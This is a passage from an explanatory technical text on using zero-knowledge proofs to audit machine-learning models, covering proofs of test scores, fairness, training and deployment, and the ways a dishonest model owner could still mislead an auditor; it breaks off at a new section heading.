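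South and colleagues measured the time to prove one output for several small models. The last column multiplies their figures by 1,000:

| Model | Parameters | One output | 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 100 s |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 48 min |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 52 min |
| LSTM, an older type of text model | 29,000 | 35 s | 9.7 hours |
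| Small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 32 days |

Provers have improved greatly since then. An owner with FlashProve and one GPU could prove a 400-billion-parameter model's score on 1,000 short multiple-choice questions in an afternoon.

The proved score is exact for the examples tested but only estimates how the model will do on others. With 1,000 randomly chosen examples, a score of 91% has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points.

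### Who chooses the test set

South and colleagues point out that an owner could train a model to do well on a known test and then serve that same model to customers. In the extreme case, the model memorises the test's 1,000 answers and the owner can produce a valid proof of 100% accuracy.

The owner should commit to the weights before the auditor picks the examples, so that the owner can't choose weights to suit the examples. *zkLLMPoT* builds its protocol around this order. The auditor should also accept only one commitment per audit, since an owner who had committed to 100 models could wait for the examples and then present whichever model did best on them. The auditor needs new examples for each audit, because the owner has to see them to run the model and could train the next version on them.

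Often only the bank has suitable data, such as records of which past borrowers repaid. In that case, the bank can commit to all its records, and a random number it cannot predict can determine which ones to test. Uddin and colleagues propose taking this number from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times. The supervisor would have to announce the date of each draw in advance. Otherwise, a supervisor who wanted to help a bank could wait for a number that selected a favourable sample.

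### Measuring fairness on a sample

The simplest measure of fairness between groups is demographic parity, which compares their approval rates. Suppose a model approves 420 of the 600 men and 248 of the 400 women in a test set. The approval rates are 70% and 62%, a gap of 8 percentage points.

A circuit can check that the gap is at most 10 points without dividing. It multiplies each group's approvals by the size of the other group, giving 420 × 400 = 168,000 and 248 × 600 = 148,800. The difference is 19,200, which is below the limit of 0.1 × 600 × 400 = 24,000.

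Another measure, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among people who deserved approval, which here means those who would have repaid. Suppose 480 of the men and 280 of the women would have repaid, and the model approves 408 and 238 of them, respectively. Both rates are 85%, so the same model has no gap by this measure. Somebody has to choose the measure before the owner proves anything. Measuring equal opportunity also requires data that banks rarely have, because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

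In their ZK-SR117 design of August 2026, Uddin and colleagues proved a demographic-parity gap, here the difference in approval rates between white and non-white applicants. They used US mortgage applications from 2022 and a logistic regression (a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability) with four features, including income and loan amount.

Adding up the results in a single circuit failed because the totals outgrew the range the circuit could handle. With 8,192 applicants, the average error was 98%. The workaround was to split 32,768 applicants into 32 batches, prove the approval counts for each batch and add up the counts outside the proof. Each proof took about four seconds, and checking all 32 took less than two seconds. The proved gap was 6.2 points, compared with 6.5 points for all 102,477 applicants in the test set.

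One batch repeatedly failed because of a single record with an absurd loan-to-value ratio, probably a placeholder code. Capping extreme values throughout the data reduced the gap for the full test set from 9.1 points to 6.5. That change is far larger than the error in the proved result, so an owner who controls the data cleaning can considerably change the score. The cleaning rules should be public and fixed before the audit.

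Their simulations also show how many applicants an auditor needs. If the limit is 5 points and the true gap is 7, a test on 1,024 applicants flags the model only 13% of the time, while a test on 32,768 flags it 89% of the time.

They also proved a measure of calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match what happens. The error was 0.33, which is very poor, but the formula may be part of the reason. It compares the share of correct predictions with the average predicted probability. If that is the probability of approval, a model that gives an applicant a 10% chance and correctly predicts a refusal appears badly calibrated. An owner can prove the result of a formula whether or not the formula is suitable.

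The ZK-SR117 design covers nine requirements drawn from the old US guidance on model risk. Uddin and colleagues proved the two measures above and applied the data-cleaning rule. They only mapped the other requirements to statements that a bank might prove. These include stress tests, changes in the applicant population and independent validation. Their experiment used a fixed string in place of the unpredictable random number and had no separate commitment to the weights.

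The ezkl compiler rejected an XGBoost test model. South and colleagues compiled a random forest with ezkl by first converting it to matrix operations, so a similar conversion might work for XGBoost.

### Bounding the gap from the weights

Running a large model on thousands of applicants inside a proof is slow. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids running the model. Its circuit calculates an upper limit on the gap between groups from the model's weights and a few statistics about each group, such as its average income and how much incomes vary within it. The proof took 343 seconds on a laptop for a network with 47 million parameters.

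The limits are too loose to be useful by themselves. One network trained on the German Credit dataset had a gap of 0.087 and a proved limit of about 2,022, although no gap can exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the limit as a score for comparing models of the same design. Fairer models got lower scores in their tests, but sometimes only slightly lower. For example, two networks with gaps of 0.095 and 0.007 scored 57.0 and 54.8.

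An owner could also manipulate the score, which for logistic regression is proportional to the size of the weights. Dividing all the weights and the cut-off by ten would reduce the score by 90% without changing any decisions. A gap measured on a well-chosen sample is better evidence.

An audit can also save work by sampling the decisions that real customers receive. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier system, OATH, that needs 7,600 proofs of inference instead of a million. An auditor stays online and chooses which decisions the owner must prove, so the owner does not supply the test set.

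### A certificate for each applicant

A model with no gap between groups can still treat two similar people differently. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each applicant a certificate of individual fairness. It certifies that the model made this decision and that nobody within a stated distance of the applicant would get a different one, whatever their sex or other protected characteristics. The distance is measured only on the unprotected features.

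Suppose the toy credit scorer, with weights 3 and 5 and a pass mark of 39, also gives men two extra points. An applicant with features 6 and 4 scores 38 as a woman and 40 as a man. Sex alone changes the decision, so the certified distance is 0. An applicant with features 4 and 2 scores 22 as a woman and 24 as a man, and fails either way. The nearest approval is 17/√34 ≈ 2.9 away for a woman and 15/√34 ≈ 2.6 away for a man, so the certified distance is the smaller one, 2.6.

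A ReLU neural network divides the space of possible applicants into flat-sided regions and behaves like a linear scorer within each one. To find the distance from an applicant to the decision boundary, the model's owner starts in the applicant's region and crosses the nearest sides one by one until the decision changes. The owner repeats this for every combination of protected characteristics and takes the smallest distance. The proof covers only the regions that the search visits. To simplify the circuit, the owner measures the distance to the infinite plane containing each side, so the certified distance may be smaller than the true distance but never larger.

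For the German Credit dataset, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average and was 43.5 kilobytes. The networks had only two hidden layers, with at most eight units each. The method is impractical for large networks because the owner has to prepare data for every region in advance, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

The certificates are also hard to interpret. The applicant who scores 22 gets a large certificate even though the model favours men. If the model gave men no extra points, the applicant who scores 38 would still get a distance of only 0.17, because that score is close to the pass mark. A small certificate may therefore reflect a borderline score rather than discrimination. The method also treats postcode as an ordinary feature, even where it stands in for ethnicity.

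*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) notes that FairProof needs no reference dataset, which removes one way to cheat, but that it gives no assurance of fairness before the model is deployed.

According to Allen and colleagues, Confidential-PROFITT (Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) proves that the owner trained a decision tree under fairness constraints, without revealing the tree or the data. An auditor can check this before the model makes any decisions. But the constraints apply to past data, so the tree may still treat new applicants unequally if they differ from the people in those data.

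### Why training is harder to prove

Training is a series of small corrections, each depending on the one before. Suppose a model predicts w × x, with a single weight w = 3. The first training record has x = 2 and a correct answer of 10, so the prediction of 6 is 4 too low. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adds 2 × x × 4 × 0.05 = 0.8 to the weight, where 0.05 is the learning rate. The weight is now 3.8. If the next record has x = 1 and a correct answer of 5, the model predicts 3.8, and the same rule raises the weight to 3.92.

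A bank that trains on 10,000 records in batches of 100 and goes through the data 20 times makes 2,000 such updates. For each one, the proof must cover running the model on the batch, working backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the errors, and changing the weights. Training also needs more precise numbers than inference. At the scale of 16 used in earlier examples, an update of 0.01 would round to zero.

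The bank can prove each update separately and commit to the weights in between, but an auditor would then have to check 2,000 proofs. With recursion, the auditor needs to check only the last proof, which covers the whole run, though the bank still has to prove every update.

In 2023, Garg and colleagues gave an early practical protocol for proving the training of logistic regression models. According to the comparison in *zkLLMPoT*, the commitments for a model with about 1,000 parameters took roughly an hour, and the proof took ten minutes and was 350 megabytes. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues' Kaizen used recursion to prove the training of deeper networks. For an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, it took 882 seconds per update and produced a 1.63-megabyte proof. At that speed, 2,000 updates would take about 20 days.

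### ZkAudit: proving the training, then answering questions

A proof of training becomes more useful if an auditor can then ask questions about the same data and weights. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built ZkAudit for this purpose. It begins with a proof of training:

1. The owner publishes a commitment to every training record.
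2. Public random numbers determine the order in which training uses the records. An owner who chose the order could use it to plant hidden behaviour in the model.
3. The owner trains the model, starting from random weights or a public pre-trained model, and proves each update.
4. The owner publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

Once the model's owner has committed to the data and weights, an auditor can send any function of them. The owner computes the answer and proves that the computation used the committed data and weights. The owner can refuse a function that would reveal too much, such as one that returns the training data.

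Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and a small film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. At the highest precision, the classifiers' accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that from ordinary training. The figures for whole training runs are estimates. For one classifier, the estimated cost was $282 for accuracy within one percentage point of ordinary training.

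They priced several audits at cloud-computing rates:

| Audit | What the owner proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship, accurate to 5 points | How an item ranks against 600 random others | $0.42 |
| Censorship, accurate to 1 point | How it ranks against 14,979 random others | $10.59 |
| Copyright | How closely each of 1,020 training images resembles a protected one | $108 |
| Make-up of the training data | How many examples come from each group | $108 |
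| Counterfactual | How recommendations change after retraining with different inputs or settings | $8,456 |

In the censorship audit, a user who suspects that a platform is suppressing an item can find out where the recommender ranks it. By a standard statistical bound, the owner needs (ln 20)/(2ε²) samples for 95% confidence that the estimate is not too high by more than ε. That is 600 samples for an ε of 0.05 and 14,979, about 25 times as many, for an ε of 0.01.

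The counterfactual audit costs much more because it requires a second proof of training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect folding, a form of recursion suited to repeated steps, to cut costs at least tenfold, but they did not implement it.

When training starts from a pre-trained model, the copyright audit's proof covers only the later training, known as fine-tuning. The audit would therefore not detect a photographer's picture that was among the millions of images used for pre-training. The result also depends on how the audit function measures resemblance, since a crude measure might miss a cropped or recoloured copy.

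### zkLLMPoT: proving only the result

The last three letters of *zkLLMPoT* stand for "proof of training", but the system, published in October 2026, does not prove any training steps. It proves how well a finished language model performs on text that the auditor chooses:

1. The auditor chooses a measure and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The owner commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the text.
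4. The owner proves the model's score on it.

The usual measure is loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next in the text. If it gives two successive words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 = 2.08. An auditor can also check fairness by comparing the losses on texts about two groups of people.

This is essentially the kind of test score that South and colleagues prove, but for much larger models. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds on 512 tokens for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. These totals add up separate timings of the main operations on artificial inputs, so a complete proof could take longer. A serious test would also need many such proofs, because 512 tokens is less than a page or two of text.

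The proof is practical at this scale because it leaves out the training steps, so the computation it needs does not depend on how long training took. But this also means that a company that had stolen its weights or trained on pirated books could produce an equally valid proof. An auditor can measure the model's loss on a particular book, and a very low loss suggests that the model trained on it. But a model may also predict a passage well because other works quote it. With ZkAudit, an auditor can check directly whether the book is in the training data that the audit covers, though only for models with a few million parameters.

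### What the owner cannot prove about the data

Invented records can make a model look fair. In the example with 600 men and 400 women, the bank could add 100 fictitious women whom the model approves. The approval rate for women would rise from 62% to 69.6%, and the gap would shrink from 8 points to 0.4. The bank could commit to these records and give a valid proof of the smaller gap.

If a credit bureau signs the records, the bank can no longer invent applicants, but the bureau may still have recorded an income wrongly. ZkAudit has the same limitation in training, since an attacker can influence the model by planting misleading records in the dataset and the proof of training will still hold. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say a full audit must also establish that the input data are valid and that the owner prepared them correctly.

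Missing records are harder to detect. If the bank leaves 1,000 refused applicants out of its dataset before committing to it, the remaining records may not show that those applicants existed. A random draw can't reveal the omission because it selects only from the committed records. Uddin and colleagues found this gap in their own design. They suggest, but have not implemented, having banks commit to the full dataset when they file the mortgage data that US regulators already require, before anyone knows which records the audit will select. To leave people out, a bank would then have to falsify a regulatory filing, which a supervisor can investigate.

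Even true and complete records may not represent the people the model will be used to assess. The bank can prove that 18.8% of the applicants in its test set are non-white, but not that the same will be true of next year's applicants. If the bank opens branches in a new region or a recession begins, a model that did well on last year's records may do badly on new ones. The auditor has to judge whether the old records are still a fair test, which requires knowing the bank's market.

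## How are proofs built into an MLOps audit?

A bank may clean new data, retrain its credit model, and test and release the new version several times a year. MLOps is the engineering practice that automates this cycle. To use zero-knowledge proofs in audits, the bank has to commit to the right files at the right moment in the cycle and keep the results in a form an auditor can check months later.

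In *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, a survey of the research, Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) take a standard list of nine development phases and group them into four stages, each with its own kind of claim to verify. The example statements here are for a bank:

| Stage | Phases it covers | What a bank might prove | Papers in the survey |
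|---|---|---|---|
| Data and preprocessing | Requirements, collection, cleaning, labelling, choice of features | It applied the published cleaning rules to the committed records | 2 |
| Training and offline metrics | Training, evaluation | The committed model scores 91% on the test set | 4 |
| Inference | Deployment | This score came from the committed model | 12 |
| Online metrics | Monitoring | This quarter's applicants still resemble those in the test set | 4 |

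Offline metrics come from a fixed test set before release, and online metrics come from the model in service.

Proofs from different stages have to be linked by shared commitments. If the bank proves that it cleaned one dataset properly and then proves that it trained the model on another, both proofs are valid, but they don't show whether the training data was properly cleaned. The training proof has to start from the same commitment that the cleaning proof ended with, and the proof of an applicant's score has to use the commitment to the weights that training produced. An auditor can then trace a score back to the raw records by comparing a few short strings.

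Online metrics are hard for a lender to use because it takes months or years to find out whether a borrower repays, but the lender can tell much sooner whether its applicants have changed. Credit analysts often use the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each band, such as an income range, with the share when the lender approved the model. For each band, they multiply the change in share by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and add the results. If the shares of low, middle and high incomes go from 20%, 50% and 30% to 35%, 45% and 20%, the index is 0.084 + 0.005 + 0.041 = 0.13. A common rule of thumb is to investigate anything above 0.1. A circuit can compute the index from counts of committed applications, using a lookup table for the logarithm.

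### What researchers had covered by 2025

Scaramuzza and colleagues searched IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library for their survey and got 1,134 results. They removed papers that did not try to verify anything, mentioned zero-knowledge proofs only in theory, or applied an existing protocol without adding to it. That left 42 papers, and the reference lists of those papers supplied another 15, for a total of 57.

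The table includes only 17 of the 57 papers. Another 26 concern federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, and the survey leaves their analysis for later. Most of the others protect or check models by different means, such as computing on encrypted data. The counts in the table add up to more than 17 because some papers cover several stages. The counts are also slightly uncertain, since the table lists four papers under training but the survey's descriptions of individual papers assign five to it.

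Inference gets the most attention. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest this is because a model's outputs are the part most exposed to outsiders, and because proving them is a hard technical problem that blocks everything else.

The survey's count of four papers on online metrics overstates what is available. Two of them, on decision trees and on the zkCNN system, prove a model's accuracy on a given dataset, which a bank could do before release. The survey classifies the same kind of proof from the ZEN compiler under offline metrics. A third paper describes FaaS, a fairness-auditing service that assumes the audited system reports its data and predictions honestly. An auditor who wanted proofs about a live service would therefore have found very little to use.

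The search probably missed some relevant work. It skipped the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post new papers, because a trial search there turned up little about inference. It also excluded papers that merely apply existing protocols, although a new use of an existing tool is often what an auditor needs. The proofs of test scores that South and colleagues made with ezkl are not among the 17.

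### Five properties of a suitable proof system

In a separate review, Scaramuzza and colleagues narrowed 1,427 papers on proof systems in general to 30 and identified five properties they consider desirable for machine learning. Proofs should be non-interactive, succinct (short and quick to check) and secure against quantum computers. The system should also have a transparent setup, with no secret to destroy, and use a standard circuit format, which makes models easier to move between tools.

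At every stage, some of the 17 papers use a proof system that lacks at least one of these.

The list leaves out how long a proof takes to make, which can rule out a system that does well on everything else. It would be unwise to choose a system from the survey's comparison table alone. The table describes Groth16's setup as universal, although Groth16 needs a new setup for every circuit. It also marks a system called Marlin as quantum-secure, which contradicts the survey's own text.

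### From request letter to specification

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza et al., 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a software framework for running such audits. Scaramuzza and five co-authors first posted the paper in October 2025 and revised it substantially in 2026. In their example, which is similar to the bank in earlier sections, a financial institution has to show an auditing company that its credit-risk scores come from the approved model, without revealing the model.

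The audit begins when the auditing company sends a request letter. At the bank, an IT architect and a machine-learning engineer then choose a proof system using a decision tree. The tree branches by the purpose of the audit, then the lifecycle stage, then the model type, and ends in a list of candidate protocols. If no protocol in the research fits that combination, the architect has to look for another approach.

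They record the result in a document called the ZKP Traceability Specification. For this audit it might read:

| Entry | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Show that credit scores come from the approved model |
| Lifecycle stage | Inference |
| Item under audit | The approved neural network |
| Proof system | ezkl |
| Trade-offs accepted | Trusted setup; not secure against quantum computers; the proof does not cover the running service |

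The document lets a later auditor see who chose the proof system and why. Someone who understands cryptography needs to review it, because the paper's own example contained errors. The sample specification in the 2025 version described ezkl as quantum-secure and as having a transparent setup. ezkl has neither property because it uses KZG commitments, and the comparison table in the revised paper lists it as vulnerable to quantum computers.

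### Four steps and a bundle of evidence

If the bank has not run this kind of audit before, its developers write a configuration file that names the scripts and files for each step. The software then runs the audit in four steps:

1. Setup. The bank compiles the model into a circuit and obtains the public parameters.
2. Key exchange. The bank generates the keys and gives the auditor the verifying key. Many descriptions count this as part of the setup, but Scaramuzza and the co-authors separate the two because the bank and the auditor may act days apart.
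3. Proof. The bank runs the model on the input under audit and makes the proof.
4. Verification. The auditor checks the proof, and the software returns "compliant" or "non compliant".

Before and after each step, the software checks that the necessary files exist and that the steps are in the right order. These checks catch a missing file, but the bank could still supply the wrong one.

In the 2025 version, the auditor received only the proof and the verifying key, which is not enough to catch a dishonest bank. The bank could compile a circuit that gives every applicant a score of 22, generate keys for that circuit, and send the auditor a proof. The proof would pass because the verifying key belongs to the same circuit.

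The revised framework adds two items to the bundle. One is a hash that must cover the compiled circuit, the weights and the lookup tables, because a change to any of them can change the scores.

The auditor should get the reference value of this hash from the records made when the bank approved the model, not from a hash the bank first supplies during the audit. The auditor cannot recompute the hash without seeing the weights, so the proof has to link the hash to the weights. In ezkl, the bank can do this by marking the weights as hashed or fixed.

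The other addition is a Merkle root over the approved inputs, which requires the bank to show that the input is on the approved list. Otherwise, the bank could run the right model on an altered application, perhaps with a lower income, and prove the resulting score.

An approved list suits a planned test better than everyday lending, where nobody knows in advance who will apply. There, the bank could instead publish a root over each day's applications that evening, and the auditor could choose later which ones to examine. Applicants could keep a receipt showing that the root includes their application as they submitted it. Without these receipts, the bank could alter an application before including it in the root.

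### What is left for the auditor

In the 2025 version, a successful check lets the auditor issue a compliance certificate. The check doesn't justify a certificate that covers anything beyond the proved statement. The revised version more cautiously describes the proof as evidence that an auditor can use when deciding whether the bank complies.

An auditor who receives a valid bundle still has to decide whether the model should have been approved, whether the approved inputs are accurate and varied enough, and whether the purpose in the specification matches what the law requires. The bundle also covers only the committed files, so the auditor needs other evidence that the same model is in service.

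A "non compliant" result also needs interpretation. A proof can fail because the bank used a different model, but also because an input exceeded the range of a lookup table or someone supplied an outdated key. The auditor should find the cause before accusing the bank.

Each ZKMLOps audit covers a single output. To check a year of lending, the auditor would have to pick a random sample of decisions and ask for a proof of each. If the bank had used another model for 1% of its decisions, and that model gave different scores, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those decisions 95% of the time. At the speeds measured for small models, the bank could make 300 proofs in about three minutes.

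### Replacing one proof system with another

Proof systems improve quickly, so a bank that builds its audit software around one may soon want another. ZKMLOps keeps its central program separate from the cryptography. The central program specifies only the four steps of an audit and the files each step needs. Separate scripts handle the work specific to ezkl or another tool, so developers can add a tool by writing scripts for the four steps and a configuration file, without changing the rest.

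This makes the software easy to replace, but the existing evidence is harder to carry over. A new tool compiles the model into a different circuit, so the hash changes and someone has to confirm that the new hash belongs to the approved model. The new circuit may also round numbers differently, so the bank should rerun its accuracy and fairness tests on it. The bank also has to keep the old verifier, keys and public parameters for as long as anyone might need to check the old proofs.

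The 2025 version of the paper includes tests that show why a bank might want to switch. Scaramuzza and the co-authors compared four tools on a virtual machine with eight processor cores, averaging ten runs for each result. These are the times to prove one output:

| Network | ezkl | Groth16 | STARK | GKR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feed-forward network | 0.49 s | 0.75 s | 5.2 min | – |
| Small image network | 1.4 s | 0.80 s | 43 min | – |
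| Digit classifier (MNIST) | 18.3 s | 4.2 s | – | – |
| LeNet-5, an early image classifier | 65.7 s | 18.8 s | – | 0.33 s |

For LeNet-5, the GKR prover, which comes from the research behind zkCNN, was about 200 times as fast as ezkl. It would be the obvious choice for a bank whose model it supports. Groth16 had by far the smallest proofs, at about 805 bytes each, while ezkl's proofs grew from 24 kilobytes for the smallest network to 767 kilobytes for LeNet-5.

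The STARK tool comes closest to having all five desired properties, but it took 43 minutes to prove a network that ezkl proved in 1.4 seconds. Much of this difference probably comes from the implementation, which used Cairo, a general-purpose programming language. A STARK designed for neural networks could be much faster, as FlashProve's hash-based proofs suggest.

### Timings on small models

For the revised version, they measured complete audits on an Apple M4 Pro, a processor for desktop and laptop computers. They used a logistic regression and a small neural network for data in tables, which are the kinds of model that a bank might use for credit scoring:

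| Model and tool | Proving time | Verification time | Data sent to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ezkl | 0.6 s | 135 ms | 33.2 KB |
| Logistic regression, snarkjs (Groth16) | 0.4 s | 327 ms | 20.7 KB |
| Small neural network, ezkl | 0.7 s | 138 ms | 20.8 KB |

The bank could prove 1,000 logistic-regression scores a day in about ten minutes with ezkl. The prover overhead hardly matters for a model this small, even though proving a score takes roughly 130,000 times as long as computing it. That ratio is far higher than a large language model's because the logistic regression runs in less than five millionths of a second, while even the smallest proof requires a fixed amount of work.

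The 20.7 kilobytes for snarkjs must include more than the proof, which was only about 805 bytes in the earlier tests. The rest is probably the verifying key and the public values.

Orchestration (starting scripts, moving files and checking conditions) took 29 to 38% of the total time. Switching between ezkl and snarkjs changed this share by no more than five percentage points, which supports the claim that the framework treats different tools alike, at least for the two tested. The runs were very short, and the share should shrink for larger models if the orchestration work stays about the same.

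### The MobileNet result

The framework was tested on larger models using five versions of MobileNet-v2, an image classifier that Google designed for phones. The versions differ in width, which sets the number of channels in each layer, and in input image size.

| Width | Image size in pixels | Parameters listed | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 96 × 96 | 415,000 | 7.88 s |
| 0.50 | 128 × 128 | 720,000 | 7.83 s |
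| 0.75 | 160 × 160 | 1,475,000 | 7.75 s |
| 1.00 | 192 × 192 | 2,250,000 | 7.87 s |
| 1.00 | 224 × 224 | 3,500,000 | 7.80 s |

According to the paper, the smallest version needs 60 million multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition) and the largest needs 1,820 million. The largest needs about 30 times as many operations, but the proving times differed by less than 2%.

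The paper attributes the flat proving times to ezkl padding every circuit to the same fixed number of rows. Padding can have this effect because the number of rows in ezkl's grid is a power of two, and the prover has to process the empty rows as well as the full ones. In a grid with 131,072 rows, a model that needs 5,000 of them takes about as long to prove as one that needs 130,000.

This explanation works only if the largest network fits into the grid, and a grid that takes 7.8 seconds to prove seems far too small for it. In the 2025 tests, ezkl took 65.7 seconds on LeNet-5, which needs only about 400,000 multiply-accumulate operations. The full-size MobileNet needs hundreds of times as many. The newer computer is unlikely to account for the difference, since small networks took about as long to prove on both machines.

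Other published timings for MobileNet are much longer. Chen and colleagues' ZKML compiler, which uses the same family of proof systems as ezkl, took about 20 minutes to prove one output of a 3.5-million-parameter version. ZkAudit's image classifiers were also versions of MobileNet-v2. Its fastest proof of a training step on one image took six times as long as ZKMLOps' proof for the full-size network, though a training step requires more computation than a single output.

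Even if the circuit used a shortcut such as Freivalds' test to check the matrix products, it would still need rounding and range checks for each activation, and the largest version has about 15 times as many activations as the smallest.

The sizes in the paper are also doubtful. MobileNet-v2's designers counted about 300 million multiply-accumulate operations for the full-size network, a sixth of the paper's figure. The network's parameter count does not depend on image size, yet the list gives 2.25 million for one full-width version and 3.5 million for the other. The higher number probably includes the final classification layer and the lower one does not.

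Proving time did not vary with model size in the ZKMLOps test, perhaps because the compiled circuits contained only part of each network, or the same small stand-in every time. The code and benchmarks are public, so anyone can check by recompiling the five models and counting the constraints in each circuit. Until somebody does, the test shows that ZKMLOps can carry out its steps with five different model files, but not how proving time grows with model size. The 7.8 seconds per proof is therefore not a reliable estimate for a bank with a large image model.

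### No real audits yet

The paper's credit-scoring audit is an illustration. No bank or auditing company took part, and the experiments covered only inference. Scaramuzza and the co-authors hope to support the whole lifecycle, and they plan case studies with companies and workflows for fairness and robustness. Balan, Learney and Wood had proposed a verifiable pipeline from raw data to finished model earlier in 2025, but Scaramuzza and colleagues note in the survey that nobody had built that one either.

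Nobody seems to have published an account of a real firm using zero-knowledge proofs to satisfy an outside auditor about its model. Chen and colleagues came closest to a commercial system when they proved outputs of a model from Twitter's recommender, but this was a speed test without an auditor.

A trial with a real bank could reveal problems that benchmarks cannot. The bank's model might not compile, as happened when Uddin and colleagues tried XGBoost with ezkl. The staff who approved the model might not have kept a hash of it. An auditor might also decide that checking the proof, the circuit and the specification takes more expertise than inspecting the model under a confidentiality agreement.

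## What can be wrong when the proof is accepted?

An auditor can accept a valid proof and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The proved statement may be weaker than it sounds, or the bank may use a different model for its real decisions. The circuit or the verifier may contain a mistake, or someone may break the cryptography. The first two problems are probably the most likely, because a dishonest bank can cause them without finding any flaw in the proof system.

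### Weights that are not what the owner advertises

A commitment ties a model's outputs to one set of weights. It doesn't show that the weights are good, or that they are the ones the owner advertises. If a vendor sells a scorer as "trained on ten million loans" but commits to weights trained on ten thousand, every proof of its scores will still pass. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider can exploit this to overstate the size of a language model.

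If the weights are public, the owner can publish the commitment's randomness, and anyone can recompute the commitment and check that it matches. If the weights are secret, an auditor can inspect them privately and sign the commitment. Customers then have to trust the auditor, and inspecting the weights reveals little about how well the model works. A customer who cares about quality would do better to ask for proved results on new examples than to rely on the advertised size.

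### What a pass should imply

A proved test result can be true and still misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* reports that a model can score over 99% on an audit's examples and under 30% on new examples from the same population. This can happen when the model's owner knows the audit's examples in advance. A proof of training doesn't prevent it, because the owner also chooses the training data. The paper found at least partial vulnerabilities in six of the nine published auditing protocols it examined.

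The paper therefore defines what a certification protocol must guarantee. A model that has the property should nearly always pass, and one that clearly lacks it should nearly always fail, whatever the owner does. The owner must not be able to change the model after committing to it, and the auditor must learn nothing except that the model has the property.

A protocol can make the examples independent of the model by having the auditor draw them at random from the population after the owner has committed to the model.

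Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 9% and draws 10,000 examples. To allow for sampling error, the auditor adds a margin of 2 percentage points and passes any model that gets at most 11% of the examples wrong. A model with a true error rate of 9% or less then has at least a 99.9% chance of passing, and one with a true rate above 13% has at least a 99.9% chance of failing. Models in between could pass or fail.

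With *n* examples and a margin of δ, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 2e^(−2nδ²), which here is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. Halving the margin at the same confidence takes four times as many examples. With only 1,000 examples, the auditor would need a margin of about 6 points, and a pass would show only that the true error rate is probably below about 21%.

This guarantee depends on whether the auditor can draw examples from the population that the model will serve. The paper suggests two alternatives to collecting new examples for every audit. The auditor could hide the examples using secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result without showing one another their data, or audit continuously on customers' own queries.

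The method also works only for properties that an auditor can test on examples. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained model, depends on training data that the owner supplies. The paper suggests having each person sign their own record, but leaves an efficient version to future work.

### A different model in service

Even a well-designed audit covers only the committed model and does not prove that this model is the one in service. This is the deployment gap. Scaramuzza et al. compare it to the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which software made cars behave differently during emissions tests. A bank could keep its approved model for audits and score real applicants with another. It can narrow the gap with a proof for every answer, signed logs or hardware attestation.

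The most direct approach is to provide a proof with every answer. The applicant checks that the committed model gives this score for this application, so it no longer matters which model the bank ran first. Each proof takes less than a second for a small credit scorer, but for a large language model, an overhead of 70 to 95 times makes this impractical for most services.

Applicants must also check their proofs against the commitment that the auditor approved. Otherwise the bank could commit to a second model and give some applicants proofs that match it. The auditor can prevent this by signing and publishing the approved commitment. The proof covers only the score, so if a loan officer can override the score, the applicant needs other evidence about the final decision.

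Signed logs take much less computation. The bank records every application and answer in a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. It regularly sends the auditor a signed copy of the latest hash. If the bank later changes an old entry, all the hashes after it change, and the chain no longer matches the signed copies. The auditor can pick entries at random and ask for proofs that the committed model gave those answers.

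Scaramuzza and co-authors tested this kind of sampling on 300 inputs to a logistic regression. Proving every answer took about 600 milliseconds per answer. Proving one in ten reduced the average to 59 milliseconds per answer, and proving one in a hundred reduced it to 5.7. They also tried one in a thousand, but that result means little because a run of 300 inputs usually wouldn't include any proofs.

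The bank writes the log, so it could score an applicant with an unapproved model and log the answer that the approved model would have given. Applicants can catch this only if they keep signed receipts and compare them with the log. A log that records only which model files the server loaded is even weaker, because the bank could load the approved file and never use it.

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that can attest to the code it runs. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the processor. When the bank's scoring software starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash. If the software also hashes the weights it loads, the signed message can include that hash, and an applicant can compare both hashes with the approved values. The same environment should also sign each answer. Otherwise, the bank could attest to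 one machine and take its scores from another.

Hardware attestation takes far less computation than a proof, but applicants have to trust the processor's manufacturer. A flaw in the processor's internal code, or a side channel that leaks secrets through timing or power use, could expose the weights and let the bank fake the attestation. The bank also owns the machine, so the party that applicants distrust has unlimited physical access to it.

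For a small credit scorer, proving every decision is the best choice because it doesn't require trusting the bank's log or the hardware manufacturer. For a large model, the bank could combine attestation with a log and prove only sampled or disputed answers.

### A missing constraint

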